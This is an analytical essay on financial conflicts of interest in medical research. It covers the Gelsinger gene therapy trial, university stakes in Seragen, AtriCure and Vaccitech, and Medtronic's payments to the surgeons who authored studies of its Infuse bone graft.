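The FDA also objected to Gelsinger's place in the dosing order. In December 1996 Wilson had agreed by telephone, and recorded in a memo, that each dose group would include at most one man, always as the third participant, because men with the deficiency could be more fragile. Gelsinger was the second participant in his group. Penn replied that nothing in Gelsinger's medical chart connected his sex with his death. Keeping to the agreement would have delayed his infusion but would not necessarily have prevented it.

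### The earlier liver reactions

The protocol classed Grade I and II reactions as mild and Grade III and IV as significant. A single Grade III reaction was supposed to halt the study. In its 2000 letter, the FDA listed five participants who had Grade III reactions that might have been due to the dose and had no other explanation, and the study had continued after each reaction. Two of the five participants had raised liver enzymes, a sign of liver damage. All four people in the fourth dose group had Grade III reactions of some kind, at about a tenth of the dose Gelsinger later received.

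The FDA's role complicates the charge, because the agency acknowledged that Wilson had discussed some of the Grade III reactions with its staff, who had each time allowed him to enrol another person. By 2002 it had narrowed the accusation to the two participants with raised liver enzymes. Wilson told Scientific American that the reactions were "the kind of toxicity we would have expected" from the animal work and that the team had thought them manageable. That explains why the researchers were not alarmed, but the rule still applied to them. They had rewritten the relevant section of the protocol in 1998, but the FDA disregarded the new version because Wilson had never submitted it.

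Wilson's reports to Penn's ethics committee are harder to defend. In August 1998 he wrote that there had been no significant toxicity related to the treatment. Less than two months earlier, one participant's liver enzymes had risen to between five and eight times the upper limit of normal. On 9 August 1999, five weeks before Gelsinger's infusion, he wrote that no serious adverse effects had occurred and that "all participants have remained well". The FDA found that six people had experienced Grade III reactions since the previous year's report. The table attached to the 1999 report listed one participant's liver reaction and two fevers as Grade II when they had been Grade III.

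Wilson answered that later annual reports had corrected earlier mistakes. The FDA replied that a correction a year late did not help a committee that had to decide in the meantime whether to keep raising doses. Team members shared in the decisions to continue, and FDA staff had agreed to some of them, but the FDA attributed the reports to Wilson alone.

### The monkeys and the consent form

In 1995 the consent form disclosed that monkeys and mice had died after high doses of a similar virus. Penn's ethics committee approved that wording and told the researchers not to change it without permission. The form Gelsinger signed did not mention the deaths. Fretwell Wilson concludes that the committee did its job and then trusted the researchers to respect its decision. In his article, James Wilson does not say who removed the sentence. He lists the many bodies that reviewed the form, and accepts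 that the team could have done better.

In October 1998, while the OTC trial was running, the institute gave monkeys very high doses of several versions of the vector in a study for a separate cancer trial. Two animals that received related vectors developed a severe clotting disorder, and the researchers put them down within five days. A third, which had received the version used in the OTC trial, showed symptoms of the same disorder within two days. The team infused one more OTC participant that November and another about four months later without adding a warning to the consent form.

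Wilson's defence is that the animals given the trial's version survived a dose that had killed other animals, with only small bleeds under the skin and temporary abnormalities. The team discussed the results, decided that they added nothing to what regulators already knew, and planned to include them in the next annual report to the FDA. Penn also said in 2000 that the study had no significant implications for the trial's safety. This view has some merit, because the dose was about 17 times Gelsinger's. But the results showed that the newer vector could still cause abnormal clotting, one of the complications Gelsinger suffered. In 2001 Wilson conceded to the FDA that the form should have carried the warning. He later wrote that the decision not to report the results promptly was ultimately his, as sponsor.

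The consent form warned that liver inflammation could be life-threatening and that a transplant might be necessary. Paul Gelsinger, Jesse's father, wrote in *A comment from Paul Gelsinger on gene therapy and informed consent*, posted on Bioethics Today, that the form and the investigators had spelled out the risks fairly well. He objected to what the investigators told him in conversation. One of them said that earlier participants had had only flu-like symptoms. Batshaw then telephoned to say that the latest patient's ability to excrete ammonia had improved by 50%. Paul Gelsinger said that he and Jesse "totally dropped" their guard, and he learned only after Jesse's death that the treatment had never worked in anyone.

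The form also stated that Penn, Wilson and Genovo had a financial interest in a successful outcome. Few trials disclosed that much at the time, although the sentence was on page 11 and gave no amounts. More detail might not have dissuaded Gelsinger. In a survey that Fretwell Wilson cites, 80% of patients in cancer trials were unconcerned about their doctors' financial ties, though those patients needed treatment for cancer and Gelsinger was reasonably well.

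### The lawsuits and the 2005 settlement

The family sued in September 2000. The defendants included Wilson, Raper, Batshaw, Penn, Genovo, two children's hospitals, Caplan, and William Kelley, the medical school's former dean, who had recruited Wilson and held patents in the field. The claims included wrongful death, a defective product, fraud, and lack of informed consent. The parties settled within about six weeks for an undisclosed sum, and the family dropped Kelley and Caplan from the case.

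The Justice Department brought a separate civil case under the False Claims Act, a law against obtaining federal money by false statements. It alleged that the researchers and their institutions had misled NIH, the FDA and the ethics committees, and had failed to obtain proper consent. In a February 2005 settlement, Penn agreed to pay $517,496, and the Children's National Medical Center in Washington, Batshaw's employer, agreed to pay $514,622. Both institutions promised stronger oversight of research.

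Wilson agreed that until February 2010 he would not sponsor any FDA-regulated trial and would work with human participants only under restrictions. He also had to take training, accept monitoring, and lecture and write about the lessons of the case. In return, the FDA ended its attempt to disqualify him. Raper and Batshaw accepted lighter restrictions. Nobody admitted wrongdoing. Fretwell Wilson's *Estate of Gelsinger v. Trustees of University of Pennsylvania* (2009) cautions against reading the payments as proof of guilt, because such a federal investigation puts great pressure on defendants to settle, whatever the merits.

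### Whether the shares made a difference

None of the violations the FDA charged concerned Wilson's shares, and neither did the Justice Department's allegations as Steinbrook lists them. The claim that money influenced the trial is an inference from the stake and the errors. The best evidence for it is that most of the serious errors helped to keep the trial going. These included infusing a participant whose ammonia was too high, continuing after Grade III reactions, telling the ethics committee that everyone was well and leaving out the monkeys. If carelessness alone had caused the errors, some of them should have slowed the trial down.

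Ambition or sincere belief in the treatment would also produce this pattern, and Wilson admits to some of both. He describes academic medicine as a competition for recognition, and says of gene therapy in the 1990s that he and his colleagues "were drawn into the simplicity of the concept". The basic idea was reasonable. In March 2026 NeurologyLive reported, in *DTX301 Gene Therapy Lowers Ammonia Levels in Ornithine Transcarbamylase Deficiency*, that another company's gene therapy, which uses a different type of virus, had cut patients' ammonia exposure by 18% in a placebo-controlled trial of 37 people.

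Overstretched staff are another partial explanation. The institute's quality assurance group never had more than seven people for as many as seven research programmes, and a single nurse could be overseeing three trials. The workload could explain the missed blood tests and poor records that the FDA also found, but it is a less convincing explanation for the letter of August 1999, because Wilson had attended the team's meetings.

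After Gelsinger's death, NIH and the FDA reminded gene therapy researchers of their duty to report adverse events. NIH soon received nearly 700 reports, some of them about deaths before his. If so many other teams had also failed to report harm, Penn's failures are weaker evidence that Wilson's shares influenced the trial. The comparison is rough, and it would be more useful if anyone had counted how many of the other investigators held equity.

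The shares also gave Wilson a reason for caution, since a death in the trial was among the worst things that could happen to Genovo. He is very unlikely to have knowingly risked a participant's life for the company's sake. If the money influenced him, it more likely made ambiguous warnings easier to explain away. Steinbrook does not list Raper or Batshaw among Genovo's shareholders, though he reports that some past and present institute staff owned shares. If Raper's clinical team owned none, the people who decided to overlook the ammonia readings had no direct stake in Genovo, though Wilson could have influenced them.

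Fretwell Wilson subtitled her article "New Evidence of the Influence of Money and Prestige in Human Research", but she concedes that influence can probably never be proved in such a case unless the researcher confesses. She also accepts that the trial might have gone exactly the same way if James Wilson had sold his shares. Her papers do prove that Penn knew about his stake, could estimate its value and had asked in advance how it might affect his judgment.

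Wilson's position has shifted. After the death he said that the prospect of financial gain had "played no role in any clinical decisions". By 2009 he had decided that the influence of money on research "can be insidious and very difficult to rule out", including in the OTC trial. He was admitting uncertainty rather than guilt. The settlement required him to write about the lessons of the case, so his written regret is weak evidence of what he privately thought. But he also expressed regret in person, telling Scientific American that he was sorry and that, knowing what he now knew, he would not have gone ahead.

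Wilson's article proposes that people with financial conflicts should not conduct trials or hold final authority over them, though they could still help with design and interpretation. The rule would have left much of his own work unchanged, because he already had no contact with participants. But it would have required a sponsor without shares, and the sponsor decided what to do about the monkey results. Penn's 2003 policy went further by barring investigators from holding any equity in a private company that sponsored their trial, unless the university found compelling circumstances.

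Paul Gelsinger defended the researchers for nearly three months, until a public meeting in December 1999 convinced him that they had kept information from him. He thinks they were "blinded by ambition and greed" rather than "bad men doing evil", and says their data clearly showed they should stop. He also says that Penn's conflict-of-interest committee basically ignored the financial conflicts, but the minutes contradict this. He made a stronger criticism of the committee system in 2003, when he told The Daily Pennsylvanian, in *Corporate-funded studies a concern*, that the people who oversee research are university employees who want to keep their jobs "by not creating waves".

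Wilson stayed at Penn for many years and turned to viruses that provoke a weaker immune reaction. One of them is used in Zolgensma, a treatment for spinal muscular atrophy that the FDA approved in 2019, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How UPenn's Jim Wilson became a big deal in gene therapy*. In 2020 he co-founded iECURE, which began testing a gene therapy in infants with OTC deficiency. He later left Penn to run another biotechnology company.

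## Universities that own shares in companies whose products their researchers test

Penn owned only a small part of Genovo, but it also employed James Wilson and ran the committees that reviewed his shares and the ethics of his trial. A university or hospital has an institutional conflict of interest when it holds a stake in a product that its staff test. The Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009) also applies the term to senior officials whose decisions for the institution could affect their own investments. For example, a dean might own shares in a device company and decide which researchers get laboratory space.

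### How a university comes to own part of a company

Universities often acquire shares in a new company by licensing a patent to it, because the company may have little cash and pay partly in shares. Stanford University's *Research Policy Handbook* describes this arrangement, and also allows for the university to invest its own money in the company alongside other backers. Under Stanford's policy, an institutional conflict arises once a Stanford investigator begins studying the licensed product in people.

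Some universities invest through a venture fund, which buys stakes in young companies. Oxford Sciences Innovation, for example, managed a £600 million fund for Oxford spinouts, according to the Nuffield Department of Medicine's *Flu vaccine spinout secures a further £20m in funding* (2018). A university can also buy a company directly, as Boston University did.

Good figures for universities' total holdings are hard to find. In 2006, a survey of 190 US institutions counted 553 new start-up companies and 697 new products based on their research. The Institute of Medicine points out that the survey did not record how many of these the institutions had a financial stake in.

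If a doctor owns shares in the company whose product is being tested, a hospital can give the trial to a colleague who owns none. This doesn't remove the conflict when the hospital itself owns shares. The people who would review the conflict work for the hospital, which stands to gain, and its president's reputation may depend on its finances. Many American hospitals also review the ethics of their own trials. The Cleveland Clinic's review board, for instance, reviews all research on people done there.

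An ethics committee member gains nothing directly if the university's shares double in value, so has much less reason than a founder to favour the company. The Institute of Medicine accepts that the university's gains often pay for worthwhile research or patient care, but it thinks this makes the conflict easier to ignore, because a decision that helps the company can look like loyalty to the university. How much the conflict matters probably depends on the size of the stake. Penn's $1.4 million stake in Genovo was unlikely to sway anyone there, but a stake whose loss would force budget cuts might.

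### Boston University and Seragen

Seragen, a company in Hopkinton, Massachusetts, developed drugs from the research of John Murphy, a Boston University scientist. Murphy joined part of the diphtheria toxin to a molecule that binds to certain cancer cells, so that the toxin would enter those cells and kill them.

The university became Seragen's main investor in 1987, initially paying $26.2 million. When other investors refused to put in more, it took on the company's entire running costs. *BU writes off $16m of Seragen stake* (Gosselin, *Boston Globe*, 1989) put these costs at between $800,000 and $1 million a month. By the end of 1989 the university had an estimated $60 million tied up in Seragen, about a third of its endowment and similar funds. It had decided to write off $16.4 million, bringing its acknowledged losses to more than $26 million. Its spokesman maintained that Seragen had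 met or exceeded all its scientific and budgetary goals.

The university owned 92.2% of Seragen before the company sold shares to the public and 70.2% afterwards, according to Pink Sheet, a drug industry newsletter. John Silber, the university's president, sat on Seragen's board, and the company's chairman was a university trustee. Seragen then had 12 million shares, and BioWorld, a biotechnology newsletter, reported that they were trading at $12.25. The university's stake was worth about $103 million on paper.

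The university's doctors were testing Seragen's drugs. Francine Foss, an assistant professor at its medical centre, presented early results in cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a cancer that affects the skin. Van Brunt reported that tumours had shrunk or disappeared in five of 11 patients whom standard treatment had not helped. Whether or not Foss owned shares, her employer owned most of the company. Boston City Hospital, where the university's medical school taught, was one of three sites for an HIV trial, along with Beth Israel and Johns Hopkins, according to Pink Sheet's *Seragen*. In Oncology NEWS International's *Fusion Product Delivers Potent Toxin to Malignant Cells*, Murphy said that the drugs were safe and well tolerated. Filings indexed by BamSEC show that he had been a consultant to Seragen since 1992.

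The university's role grew again in 1997. In February it agreed to provide Seragen with manufacturing and clinical-trial services, under Seragen's *Service Agreement* (1997). Late that year it paid $5 million for the company's manufacturing and trial-administration operations, and about 100 Seragen employees moved to a new university company, according to BU Bridge's *BU launches Marathon Biopharmaceuticals* (1998). The university now held shares in Seragen, supplied it with services, employed the drug's inventor and owned the business that administered the company's trials.

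Nothing in these accounts shows that the stake distorted a result. According to Seachrist, Seragen applied for approval using its earlier data and a phase 3 trial that compared two doses in 71 patients. About 30% of those patients responded, compared with 45% of the 11 patients in Foss's early group. With so few patients, the early group's true response rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 17% to 77%, so the drop is not evidence of bias. The phase 3 trial was also run at several centres, and a Duke University dermatologist was the lead author of the published report. The FDA approved the drug in 1999. In a later trial with a placebo group, 44% of patients given the drug responded, compared with 16% of those given the placebo.

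The university's investment did much worse than the drug. Seragen kept running out of cash, and the university, which by then owned 51% of the company, guaranteed $11.8 million of Seragen's bank loans, BioWorld reported. In return, the guarantors received warrants, or rights to buy shares at a fixed price of $4.75. Nasdaq delisted the company in 1997. The next year, its shares stood at $0.47 just before the announcement of its sale to Ligand Pharmaceuticals, according to Osborne (1998). At that price, 96% below $12.25, the warrants were not worth exercising, and the shares worth $103 million after the public offering would have been worth about $4 million.

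### The Cleveland Clinic and AtriCure

The Cleveland Clinic's stake in AtriCure was less direct. AtriCure made a device for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Surgeons use it to burn lines of heart tissue near the veins from the lungs, leaving scars that block stray electrical signals. The FDA had cleared the device for use on soft tissue but not specifically for atrial fibrillation. Doctors may legally use a device in ways the FDA has not approved, but their patients then depend even more on the surgeon's judgment of the evidence.

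In December 2005 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Cleveland Clinic had invested in a venture fund that owned AtriCure shares. The clinic's chief executive, the heart surgeon Toby Cosgrove, had overseen its venture capital activities. He also stood to receive royalties on a second AtriCure product, a clip named after him.

Clinic surgeons were using the AtriCure device and publishing their results. A 2005 paper by Marc Gillinov and colleagues, including Cosgrove, described a series of operations on 513 patients. It was not a randomised trial, so the surgeons' choice of patients and procedures could have affected the results. The newspaper reported that the clinic had not generally told patients about its financial interest. It also reported that surgeons in Cleveland and at the University of Cincinnati had written favourable studies of the device, in at least two cases without disclosing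 their ties to AtriCure. A patient reading about the device could therefore have taken the clinic's support for it as disinterested.

In February 2006 AtriCure's chief executive said that the clinic had withdrawn from a trial and suspended a training programme involving the company's products. AtriCure's shares fell 22%. Kensik (2006) reported a different explanation from Gillinov, who said he had left the trial because it involved too few patients to be worth the effort, and that the training was continuing except for one session with a scheduling conflict. Both accounts could be partly true, and work on the clip continued.

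Cosgrove later cut his industry ties but kept royalties from five companies, according to *Cleveland Clinic Discloses Doctors' Industry Ties*. The clinic also began publishing its doctors' industry ties. Cosgrove argued that the clinic should manage conflicts of interest without automatically eliminating them, because working with industry encourages innovation.

The clinic was harder on one of its cardiologists, Jay Yadav. FDAnews' *Cleveland Clinic Releases Heart Doctor for Conflict of Interest* reports that its board of governors removed him in August 2006 for failing to disclose his interest in a stroke-prevention device. The cases differ because Yadav was accused of hiding his interest from the clinic, while the clinic knew about its own investments. But the clinic could dismiss a doctor for breaking its rules, and it had no comparable way to discipline itself. It issued its first policy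 on its own conflicts, *Institutional Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2012), almost seven years after the newspaper reports.

In 2011 the FDA approved a version of AtriCure's system for some patients with atrial fibrillation who were having open-heart surgery. Clinic patients still had reason to want to know about the investment when deciding whether to have the procedure.

### Oxford and Vaccitech

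Sarah Gilbert and Adrian Hill, vaccine researchers at Oxford's Jenner Institute, founded Vaccitech in 2016. The company licensed a method they had developed, which uses a harmless chimpanzee cold virus to carry part of a germ's genetic code into the body. By 2018 it had raised £30 million, some of it from Oxford Sciences Innovation. Oxford used the same method for its COVID-19 vaccine. In April 2020, Vaccitech and the university announced that AstraZeneca would develop and manufacture the vaccine (Vaccitech, 2020).

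AstraZeneca promised to sell the vaccine without profit during the pandemic, but Vaccitech was entitled to royalties and milestone payments. When Vaccitech planned to list on the US stock market, City A.M.'s *Oxford scientist set for £15m payday in Vaccitech flotation* valued Gilbert's shares at up to $20 million. Heles reports in *Vaccitech injects shares into public market* that the company raised more than $110 million at $17 a share.

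As with Genovo, a successful trial could also raise the value of everything else that used the method. After the first trial results in 2020, Vaccitech's chief executive said these results further validated the technology behind several of the company's other products.

The university sponsored the trials, but Vaccitech's two founders did not control all the important judgments. The chief investigator was Andrew Pollard, an Oxford paediatrician who was not a founder. An ethics committee of the National Health Service, outside the university, reviewed the British trials, and an independent safety board followed the results. Reviewers who did not know which injection a participant had received decided whether each illness counted as a case of COVID-19. In Britain the comparison group received a meningitis vaccine, which can also cause a sore arm, so it was harder for participants to guess their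 group.

Some British participants in the Oxford team's vaccine trial received about half the intended first dose because of a measurement error. The team had measured more virus in a batch from a contract manufacturer than the manufacturer had found with a different test. The team relied on its own measurement, which an ingredient in the vaccine had inflated, and reduced the volume of each injection. With the regulator's agreement, it kept the affected participants in the trial and gave them a standard second dose. Reuters later reported that a letter to participants had presented the two dose levels as a chance to learn how well each worked, without calling the lower dose a mistake.

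The first efficacy results, in late 2020, combined data from trials in Britain and Brazil. Efficacy is the percentage by which a vaccine reduces the risk of disease. The published figures adjust for differences such as length of follow-up, so they differ slightly from figures calculated from the raw counts.

| Group | Cases among vaccinated | Cases in comparison group | Efficacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
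| Two standard doses | 27 of 4,440 | 71 of 4,455 | 62.1% |
| Half dose, then standard dose | 3 of 1,367 | 30 of 1,374 | 90.0% |
| Both groups pooled | 30 of 5,807 | 101 of 5,829 | 70.4% |
| Later trial in the US, Chile and Peru | 73 of 17,662 | 130 of 8,550 | 74.0% |

The pooled figure of 70.4% combined two dosing plans, so it depended on how many people happened to have received each one and described neither. The team had decided to pool the results before seeing them, so it did not choose the method to improve the headline figure. The 90% figure for the half-dose group was fragile because it rested on 33 cases, nobody in the group was over 55, and many of them had waited longer between doses, which turned out to improve protection. *Breakthrough for Oxford's covid vaccine, co-invented by Vaccitech*, a notice from the fund that had backed the company, listed both the 90% and 62% figures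 and called the vaccine safe and effective.

Britain's medicines regulator, which saw the detailed data, did not accept the higher figure and in December 2020 authorised only the regimen of two standard doses. As more cases were recorded, the efficacy estimate for the half-dose group fell to about 81%. A longer gap between doses explained much of that group's advantage.

AstraZeneca ran the later trial separately, with US government funding and a saline placebo. Every vaccinated participant received two standard doses four weeks apart. In March 2021 the company announced an efficacy of 79%. The independent safety board had seen newer data and objected that AstraZeneca might have used outdated information. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases published the objection within a day, and AstraZeneca revised the figure to 76% two days later. The final result was 74%.

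The disputed announcement came from a large drug company, and the Oxford founders were not running that trial. A safety board is useful no matter who has an incentive to present the results favorably. The second trial also provided a check on Oxford's work. Its result for two standard doses was higher than Oxford's 62.1%, though the two figures' uncertainty ranges overlapped and the trials differed in their participants and the timing of doses. If the founders' equity had inflated the original estimate for that regimen, the later result would probably have been lower.

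Neither trial was large enough to rule out very rare side effects. In spring 2021 regulators linked the vaccine to a rare and sometimes fatal combination of blood clots and low platelets. If it affected one person in 50,000, there would be roughly a 65% chance of no cases in a trial that vaccinated about 21,600 people. Doctors found it only once millions of people had received the vaccine, so an investigator without shares would also have missed it in the trials.

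### The case for university equity and the proposed remedies

Universities say their shareholdings pay for research and help to develop products that would otherwise be abandoned. A Congressional Research Service report cited by the Institute of Medicine weakens the first argument. It found that patents typically bring in only a small percentage of a university's research and development funding, and that large sums have tended to come from single blockbuster patents. Boston University lost money even on a drug that reached the market.

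The second argument is better. Other investors had refused to keep paying Seragen's costs, so development of its lymphoma drug might well have ended without the university. *Vaccitech and the Oxford-AZ COVID-19 Vaccine*, an account by Oxford's commercial arm, Oxford University Innovation, quotes an estimate that the vaccine saved 6 million lives in 2021. Vaccitech deserves only part of the credit, since university scientists, public funders and AstraZeneca did much of the work, but the spinout had attracted private money to the technology before the pandemic. Neither example shows that a university's own staff had to run the trials.

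In 2008 the main US associations of medical schools and research universities proposed a presumption against testing a product at an institution with a stake in it, unless there was a compelling reason. The University of Rochester's policy lists what would strengthen the case for an exception, including several trial sites, few participants at the conflicted institution, a mostly passive role such as collecting data, and expertise not readily available elsewhere. Oxford would have met only some of these conditions. It had rare expertise and used several sites, but it designed and sponsored the trials and enrolled thousands of people.

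If testing elsewhere would cause too much delay, another institution's ethics committee can review the trial. Outside review would have helped the Cleveland Clinic only with formal research, because surgeons can use a device in ordinary care without asking an ethics committee.

Another remedy is to separate the management of the shares from the oversight of research, so that the people who oversee research do not make investment decisions. In a survey of medical schools published in 2008, 94% of respondents said they had separated responsibility for research from investment management, but only 61% said they had separated it from the office that handles patents and licences. This separation can work when the holding is a small part of a large portfolio, but it would have done little at Boston University, where everyone knew about the investment and the president sat on the company's board.

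Only 38% of the institutions in that survey had a policy on their own financial interests, although another 37% were writing one. Federal research rules did not require one. AHLA's *Objectivity v. Commercialization*, a 2011 paper by health lawyers, noted that the rules covered individual conflicts but not institutional ones. The Institute of Medicine had asked NIH to cover institutional conflicts too, but the government left them out again when it revised the rules that year.

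The Institute of Medicine also wanted each institution's governing board to set up a committee on these conflicts, with no conflicted members and at least one outsider. Trustees are less involved in daily research than deans, but they are often wealthy investors. A *Boston Globe* investigation by Ryley and colleagues identified seven trustees of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute who, while serving, had invested in start-ups based on discoveries made there. One trustee's shares in a company he had launched had gained about $85 million in value. Boston University now requires trustees to disclose proposed investment relationships with the university to its general counsel and audit committee chairman in advance.

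A university could also sell its shares before its researchers test the product. That removes the stake, but shares in a private company can be hard to sell, and other investors may take the sale as a sign that the university has lost confidence in the product.

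## Medtronic's Infuse bone graft and the surgeons who earned royalties

Over 15 years, Medtronic, a large US medical device maker, paid more than $20 million each to some of the surgeons who wrote up the trials of its bone graft product, Infuse. Their main ties to the company were royalties, mostly on other Medtronic devices, and consulting fees. A favorable trial result therefore raised their income less directly than it could have raised the value of Wilson's stake in Genovo. Medtronic's staff also helped write the articles, so the company could influence the text regardless of what the surgeons earned.

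Spinal fusion joins two vertebrae so that they stop moving against each other, usually to relieve back pain. Traditionally the surgeon takes bone from the patient's hip to bridge the vertebrae, which leaves a second wound that can go on hurting. Infuse replaces the bone from the hip with rhBMP-2, a genetically engineered version of a human protein that makes bone grow. In the approved operation, the surgeon puts the protein inside a metal cage between the vertebrae. The main danger is that bone can also grow where it shouldn't, for example against a nerve.

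The FDA approved Infuse in 2002 for one type of lower-spine operation. Surgeons could legally use it in others, and most did. In 2009 they performed more than 140,000 fusions with Infuse, but only 21,240 (about 15%) used the approved technique, according to a Bloomberg story by Cortez and Armstrong (reposted by The Spine Market Group as *Medtronic Manipulated Bone Product Data, Senators Say*). At its peak the product brought in $800 million to $900 million a year. The unapproved uses spread after a series of journal articles described them as safe and effective, according to John Carreyrou's *Wall Street Journal* story (reposted by Ethical Doctor as *Medtronic Documents Spur New Questions*).

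### Royalties compared with shares

Medtronic said the vast majority of its payments were royalties for surgeons' patents and other contributions to its products. Several of the surgeons said they received no royalties on Infuse itself. If so, they might seem to have had no financial stake in a successful Infuse trial.

Some of the surgeons' royalties came from devices used together with the protein. Thomas Zdeblick, a Wisconsin surgeon, earned part of his royalties from the cage that holds Infuse. Steven Glassman and John Dimar, of Louisville, tested Amplify, a sister product that the FDA later declined to approve. In 2007, the year they published results, a company connected to them received $9.7 million in royalties on the rods, hooks and screws they had used in the study. Royalties on the cage probably created a stronger incentive to favor the protein than royalties on the screws, because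 a surgeon may also need screws for a fusion that uses hip bone instead.

Medtronic shares would often have been a weaker incentive than royalties. An investment analyst quoted by Cortez and Armstrong estimated that Infuse made up 2 to 2.5% of the company's equity value. If so, a surgeon with $1 million of Medtronic stock would have lost at most about $25,000 if Infuse had become worthless. A surgeon with a 5% royalty on a $2,000 cage (both numbers are invented) would earn $100 per operation, or $100,000 from 1,000 extra operations. Equity is a powerful incentive in a company like Corcept, whose value depended on one drug, but a much weaker one in a company that sells hundreds of devices.

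Royalties can also leave a surgeon freer to criticize a company than consulting fees do. A company normally owes a patent holder his royalties whatever he says about its other products, but it can decline to renew a consulting contract. A surgeon with a valuable patent still depends on the company to promote his device, however, and he may hope it will license his next one.

### What Carragee found

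In June 2011 *The Spine Journal* devoted a whole issue to Infuse. The main article was *A critical review of recombinant human bone morphogenetic protein-2 trials* (Carragee, Hurwitz and Weiner, 2011). Eugene Carragee was a Stanford spine surgeon and the journal's editor-in-chief. His team compared 13 company-sponsored publications with FDA data summaries, later studies and hospital databases. The publications covered 780 patients who had received rhBMP-2 and reported no adverse events attributable to it. Medtronic had at least partly funded all ten of the original trials behind them.

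Carragee told MPR News that "even a simple drug like aspirin would have some ill effects" and called the absence of a single attributed complication "astounding" (*Senate committee report highly critical of Medtronic*, 2012). But several of the papers claimed only that there were no "unanticipated" adverse events related to the device, according to a table of quotations in RYOrtho (2011), an orthopaedics trade publication. That wording left the authors to decide both what they had anticipated and what the device had caused. The patient counts in the table add up to 1,095 across the 13 papers, so some of the 780 patients probably appeared in more than one.

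The complications Carragee's team found varied with the operation:

| Operation | Findings for rhBMP-2 |
| --- | --- |
| Neck, from the front | An estimated 40% greater risk of adverse events soon after surgery, some life-threatening |
| Lower back, from the front | More infections, implants that moved or sank, urinary and genital problems, and retrograde ejaculation, which can make men sterile |
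| Lower back, between the vertebrae from behind | Nerve pain, bone in the wrong place, bone loss and poorer overall results |
| Lower back, alongside the vertebrae from behind | Risk equal to or greater than with hip bone; early back and leg pain in 15 to 20% of patients; more new cancers at higher doses |

News accounts conflicted on the review's overall estimate. According to the review, adverse events associated with rhBMP-2 occur in an estimated 10% to 50% of its uses in spinal fusion, depending on the operation, and the risk is 10 to 50 times the original estimates. HealthDay's *Study Design Bias Suspected in Industry Trials on rhBMP-2* incorrectly reported the second figure as a rate "10 to 50 percent higher".

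The percentages are easier to interpret than the multiple. The multiple can't be calculated if the original rate was zero, and if the rate was 0.5%, the upper limit the review gives, then 10% to 50% would be 20 to 100 times higher. But the percentages don't measure the extra harm from choosing Infuse over hip bone, because patients with hip grafts have complications too. A comparison such as the 40% greater risk in the neck is more useful for that.

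RYOrtho asked its sister company, PearlDiver, to analyze US billing records. In 2005 the complication rate was 13.6% in spine operations with these proteins and 16.7% in operations where surgeons harvested bone. By 2009 the rates were almost equal, at 8.2% and 8.1%. The comparison gives some reason to doubt that Infuse was much more dangerous overall, but the patients were not randomly assigned, and the billing code for harvesting bone was not limited to spinal surgery.

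### How harms failed to reach the articles

Some of the problems began with the trials' design. For both kinds of operation from behind, Carragee and colleagues found possible bias against the control patients, who received hip bone. They also found serious potential bias in how the trials measured pain at the hip. If a trial overstates that pain, Infuse looks better even if the authors report every number correctly.

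Investigators knew of other harms that did not appear in print. David Malone, an Oklahoma surgeon, took part in a trial in which surgeons implanted Infuse between the vertebrae from behind. At a public FDA meeting in 2002, he said that two Infuse patients had grown bone that pressed on their nerve roots and had needed more surgery. One was his own patient, who had two further operations. Regis Haid and colleagues left the reoperations out of their article on the trial and reported no unanticipated device-related adverse events. Only 34 patients in the trial had received Infuse, so two cases would have been about 6%.

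Authors could also report a finding but play it down. In a June 2011 letter, the leaders of the Senate Finance Committee cited a Medtronic-funded study from 2004 in which 75% of the Infuse patients grew bone outside the fusion area. Its authors, who had financial ties to the company, called the growth undesirable but said it did not appear to have harmed the patients. In 2008, doctors without such ties described five patients in whom the same kind of growth had caused nerve problems. Five cases cannot establish how often this happens, so both papers could be accurate, but the later one showed that the growth could cause harm.

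The letter opened a 16-month investigation, in which Medtronic handed over more than 5,000 documents. The committee's staff concluded that the company had helped write, edit or shape at least 11 of the articles without the journals' readers being told. In 2001 a marketing executive urged a surgeon to make a "bigger deal" of the hip pain that Infuse avoided. He wanted it "front and center" so that readers would not be disappointed by results that only matched those of hip bone.

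*When the Marketing Tail Wags the Research Dog*, a 2012 post on a medical ethics blog, quotes another exchange from the staff report. A draft article said that pain at the hip had gone within 12 months. Neil Beals, a Medtronic marketing employee, asked whether some patients did not still have pain there. The authors then added a sentence saying that some did, even after 24 months. The post presents this as scientists giving in to marketing, but if the trial data showed lasting pain, Beals's comment made the article more accurate.

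In June 2004 a Medtronic marketing executive advised a surgeon not to list all the adverse events possibly associated with Infuse in a manuscript. The *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* published the article the next year without a table of those events. According to Carragee, the missing events included inflammation, nerve problems and weakened bone, and reporting them could have alerted surgeons to the risks of using Infuse in the neck. In 2008 the FDA warned about its use in neck operations, after reports of swelling that blocked patients' airways.

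Peer review did not catch these omissions. Medtronic employees drafted some of the authors' replies to reviewers. In one case, according to Cortez and Armstrong, reviewers suspected that the studies were biased in favour of Infuse, but the journal published the work after hearing that three independent researchers had verified the data. The Senate staff found that Medtronic had paid one of the three $7.8 million and another $722,000.

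Readers usually could not see the authors' financial ties. The 2007 Amplify article said that its authors had received and would receive no benefits from a commercial party related to its subject. It also failed to report the probable link with cancer that ultimately led the FDA to refuse approval. Zdeblick edited the journal that published two of the papers omitting the risk of sterility.

### The payments and the replies

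Medtronic paid physician authors of its studies about $210 million between November 1996 and December 2010, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Baucus-Grassley Investigation into Medtronic Reveals Manipulated Studies, Close Financial Ties with Researchers*. More than four-fifths of the money, about $175 million, went to four physicians and one company. Zdeblick received $34 million, Scott Boden $28.8 million, Haid $25.5 million and Volker Sonntag at least $22 million. The company, which was connected to Glassman and Dimar, received nearly $65 million.

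Medtronic "vigorously" denied improperly influencing or writing any of the articles, or intending to under-report adverse events. It said it had reported the harms to the FDA and that the product's label listed them. Fauber (2012), in *Senate Investigation Reveals That Millions Were Paid for Positive Spin*, quotes the company's complaint that the report's account of the payments was misleading and unfair.

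Carragee's team found unpublished harms in FDA documents, so Medtronic had not kept everything from the regulator. But a product's label mainly covers the approved operation, and about 85% of operations using Infuse in 2009 were of other kinds. For those, surgeons relied more on the published articles.

Doug King, president of Medtronic's spinal business, also wrote to doctors that the articles had passed detailed peer review without anyone alleging gross under-reporting. But reviewers generally judge what a manuscript contains and cannot easily notice a complication it omits.

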